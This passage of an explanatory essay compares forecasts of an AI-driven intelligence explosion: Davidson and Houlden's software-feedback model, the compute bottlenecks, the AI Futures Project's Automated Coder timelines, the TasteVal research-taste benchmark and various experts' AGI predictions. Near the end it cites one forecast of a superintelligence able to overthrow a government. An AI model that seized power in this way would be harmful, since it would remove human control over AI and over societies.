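| Second doubling | 0.89 years | 1 year | 1.35 years |
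| Tenth doubling | 0.35 years | 1 year | 14.5 years |
| All ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | 6.3 years | 10 years | 53.5 years |

At r = 1.2, the times form a series (1 + 0.89 + 0.79 and so on) whose sum never exceeds about 9.2 years. Software would become infinite within that time, much as computer speed does in Solomonoff's argument. At r = 0.7, software would keep improving forever, but without an explosion.

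Davidson and Houlden's own equations add two complications. Leaving out constants, software grows at this rate:

R^λ × S^(1−β), where R = L^α × C^(1−α)

S is software, L is labour and C is computing power for experiments. The larger β is, the faster improvements become harder to find. α is the weight of labour relative to computing, and λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. r is λα ÷ β, and each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p is λα.

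The worked cases above set p to 1. Davidson and Houlden's middle values are 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ, so p is 0.3. With r at 1.2, each doubling then takes about 0.97 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about 29 times as long as the first. In their model, duplicated effort doesn't change whether progress accelerates once r is given, but it makes the acceleration much more gradual.

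They also assume a ceiling on how far software can improve. Every doubling lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. Progress can still be very fast, because they expect full automation to make software progress about eight times faster initially. Software has recently doubled about every three months, so the first doubling would take about 11 days.

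After running the model with many combinations of values, they estimate about a 60% chance that the intelligence explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into a single year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten.

### How well does anyone know r?

Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r is 1.2, but they consider anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. They start from Epoch AI's finding that the efficiency of training computer vision systems doubled about 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled, and then adjust this figure five times.

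| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

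The answer is very sensitive to these adjustments. The first multiplies r by 2, a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With the other adjustments unchanged, using 1.7 gives an r of about 1.0, and using 2.5 gives about 1.5. A modest change in one input can therefore change the forecast from an explosion to steady exponential growth. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

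Their estimate improves on Chalmers's premise that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability, because researchers can measure r and find it too low. But nobody has measured r under the conditions of the forecast. The historical data come from human researchers with a growing supply of computing power.

### Do experiments need more computing power?

A million AI researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting to use it. The dispute is over how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power.

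Davidson and Houlden's equations let labour substitute for computing. If the two have equal weight and computing stays fixed, 100 times as much labour produces 10 times as much research input, and 10,000 times as much produces 100 times. More labour always helps. If every new idea instead needed a fixed amount of computing to test, extra researchers would add nothing once the computers were fully occupied. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the "elasticity of substitution". Davidson and Houlden set it at 1, which they acknowledge is an important assumption.

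Davidson and Houlden estimate in several ways how much full automation would initially speed up software progress. Their formula gives a factor of 15. Five surveyed AI researchers gave overall estimates that imply a factor of 10, but their estimates for separate sources of speed-up imply 28. Other researchers thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power, and forecasters have used this to derive a factor of 21. Davidson and Houlden settle on 8, with a range of 2 to 32.

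The survey about having less computing power suggests a weaker bottleneck than the formula does. If labour and computing had equal weight, a tenth of the computing would cut the pace by about 68%, rather than the survey's 40%. But the survey asked people to imagine a tenth of their usual computing power, which is far from AI systems doing 900 times the usual thinking, and nobody has worked in a laboratory like that.

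Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, take seriously two bottlenecks, the computing power that experiments need and the months it takes to train a system from scratch. They think developers could work around both. More efficient algorithms have historically reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs, so Eth and Davidson suggest that each research cycle could become shorter. This is plausible for small experiments. But the more of an efficiency gain developers use to shorten a training run, the less they can use to make the resulting system more capable. Davidson and Houlden also grant that the most important experiments use about as much computing as training a leading model.

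Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has long been sceptical of such an explosion. In 2025 he and Matthew Barnett doubted that it would improve algorithms more than tenfold, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect a gain of at least several factors of ten. Kaplan's view that computing is perhaps the most important resource for AI research gives the sceptics some support, but it doesn't settle how much research AI could do with the computing it already has.

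### From AI 2027 to the Automated Coder

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion as a series of milestones:

- A superhuman coder matches the best human programmers, and companies can run many fast copies of it.
- A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human AI researcher at the whole job.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the median researcher at a leading AI company.
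- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends this superiority to every cognitive field.

The project's central forecast was eight months from the superhuman coder to the superintelligent AI researcher, and another five months to ASI. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first eight months would contain about six years of progress at recent rates. Their model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than this.

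The third milestone has the same weakness as Chalmers's comparison with a mouse, because it needs a measure of distance. Davidson and Houlden measure distance by rank. They guess that the median researcher at a leading company is about the thousandth best in the world, so reaching the best is a thousandfold improvement in rank, and going twice as far again is a millionfold improvement. But the millionfold figure extends the ranking past the best researcher, where there is no one to compare.

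In December 2025, the project published a new model built around a milestone that is easier to recognise, the "Automated Coder". An AI system reaches it when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the project's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

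The model originally predicted that date from METR's time horizons. This method was fragile because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) pointed out that changing a single parameter, the rate at which horizon growth accelerates, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It recommended more direct measures, such as "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. Its own model predicts nearly complete automation of AI research around 2032.

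The AI Futures Project now prefers uplift too. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from August, includes a simple version of the method that readers can check by hand. Uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the amount above 1. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times faster. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This gives a forecast of May 2028.

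The forecast's weakest input is its estimate of today's uplift. Anthropic's employees put it at about 4 in an April survey, but Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of METR's estimate, as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting from 1.04 with the same doubling time takes 44 months, which moves the forecast to spring 2030. Disagreement about how useful AI is to programmers now can therefore shift the forecast by almost two years.

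The project also extrapolates AI companies' revenue and compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario. It estimates that progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that several methods give similar dates, although he chose the inputs himself and the forecasters admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

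These dates assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters used to disagree about whether to allow for government intervention, and they now leave it out. This assumption serves the same purpose as Chalmers's "absent defeaters", so a treaty that stopped AI research in 2027 would not show that the forecast was wrong.

### A test of research judgement

A company could automate all its programming and still need people to decide which experiments to run. AI researchers call this judgement "research taste". *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure it, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing a problem worth solving) from tactical taste (choosing how to tackle it).

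*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the tactical part. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new AI research problems and kept them secret. In an example they left out of the test, the researcher must choose training text for a small language model from a huge collection of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The score depends on how well the resulting model predicts good text in all nine.

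Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents to separate judgement from programming skill. The AI model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment and interprets the result. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code and carries out the experiment. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

They also recruited 24 human experts, many from leading companies and universities, and gave them the same assistant and the same limits. The experts couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard.

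If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert 40, its "compute multiplier" is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among the leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

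The acceleration depends on what Jaffe and Sherburn measure. When they ignored computing time and measured only the quality of the final results from the same runs, performance doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace. Progress on a research problem usually slows as the easy gains run out, so a slightly better researcher can reach an old score in far less time without going much beyond it. Time saved is more relevant to the growth model because it acts like extra computing power. The quality of the final results is more relevant to whether AI will make discoveries that people can't.

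TasteVal is the most direct evidence yet on the ability that these forecasts depend on, but its problems are easier in important ways than those inside an AI company:

- Every problem comes with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant.
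- The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, and then ignored smaller improvements. Another leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check.
- None of the 540 AI submissions that they classified contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this may say more about what 40 hours on one chip allows than about a difference between people and machines.

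The test also leaves out strategic taste, and models look weaker on the closest available measure of it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. They scored answers against expert opinion rather than the results of carrying out the research, so a model could lose points for being right when the experts were wrong.

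Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's other assumptions. The probability that improvements in research taste alone would make progress faster and faster rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that large-scale research follows it, and that the untested parts of research taste improve equally fast.

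They also apply it to a newer economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which uses Epoch AI's index of capability. In this model, progress sustains itself only if each extra point on the index raises effective research effort by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated only about 9%, but they left out research taste. On TasteVal's trend, each point makes experimental computing about 16% more productive, and adding this makes progress self-sustaining for most plausible values of the model's other inputs. That holds only if AI does all the research. If a third of the budget still pays human researchers and experiments take more than about 30%, progress can't sustain itself for any of those values. Almost complete automation may therefore have a very different effect from complete automation.

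### Who predicts what

Forecasts that appear in headlines usually refer to AGI or superintelligence, and forecasters set the bar for these in very different places.

Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, expects AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces the forecast to an interview in *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* and gives the date as 2028 or possibly 2029.

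In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) treats AI research as a separate step. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks automating AI research will then compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed their forecasts on Patel's podcast on 27 November, and Patel summarises them in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, uses another standard. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be a superintelligence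 powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
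| Kokotajlo | An explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | An explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano | AI is powerful enough to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |

### Which disagreements are about the world?

One person could hold both Legg's forecast of 65% before 2028 and Erdil's median of 2040, because they are about different events. AI could soon do what most people can do at a desk and still take many years to automate everything. One has to ask two forecasters about the same event to find out whether they disagree.

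Hassabis's forecast could be judged by his description of AGI or by a test he has suggested, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Almost nobody could pass that test, so a system might have ordinary human ability across a broad range of tasks and still fail. Two people using different standards could therefore watch the same machine and disagree about whether his forecast was right.

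Whether an AI system meets Christiano's standard depends on how hard a government is to overthrow as well as on what the system can do, so the same system could count as a superintelligence in one country but not in another. The standard makes sense for someone worried about losing control, but it makes the forecast a poor guide to how capable AI will be.

Erdil and Kokotajlo give different probabilities for the same event, and Erdil attributes the difference to the loop that Forethought modelled. He doubts that better AI could keep improving itself by many factors of ten with a fixed pool of computing power and roughly fixed data, and puts the chance at 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. Their disagreement is about facts, so a definition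 of intelligence would not settle it. Better measurements of r would help, as would seeing how much progress AI researchers make when their computing supply stops growing.

Another factual disagreement is about what will follow from automating engineering. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Lambert agrees that AI models will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier but not to change the nature of the models dramatically. In Chalmers's terms, Lambert accepts rapid growth in one capacity but doubts that the others will follow. Patel expects them to follow, though he concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities and can't simply take over all office work.

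The recent record favours the faster forecasts, at least for things that people can count. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own March 2025 projection of what AI could do by the end of 2026, which assumed that existing trends would continue, was also too slow. However, a good record on existing trends is only weak evidence about the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo, which concerns a feedback loop that has never run without human researchers.
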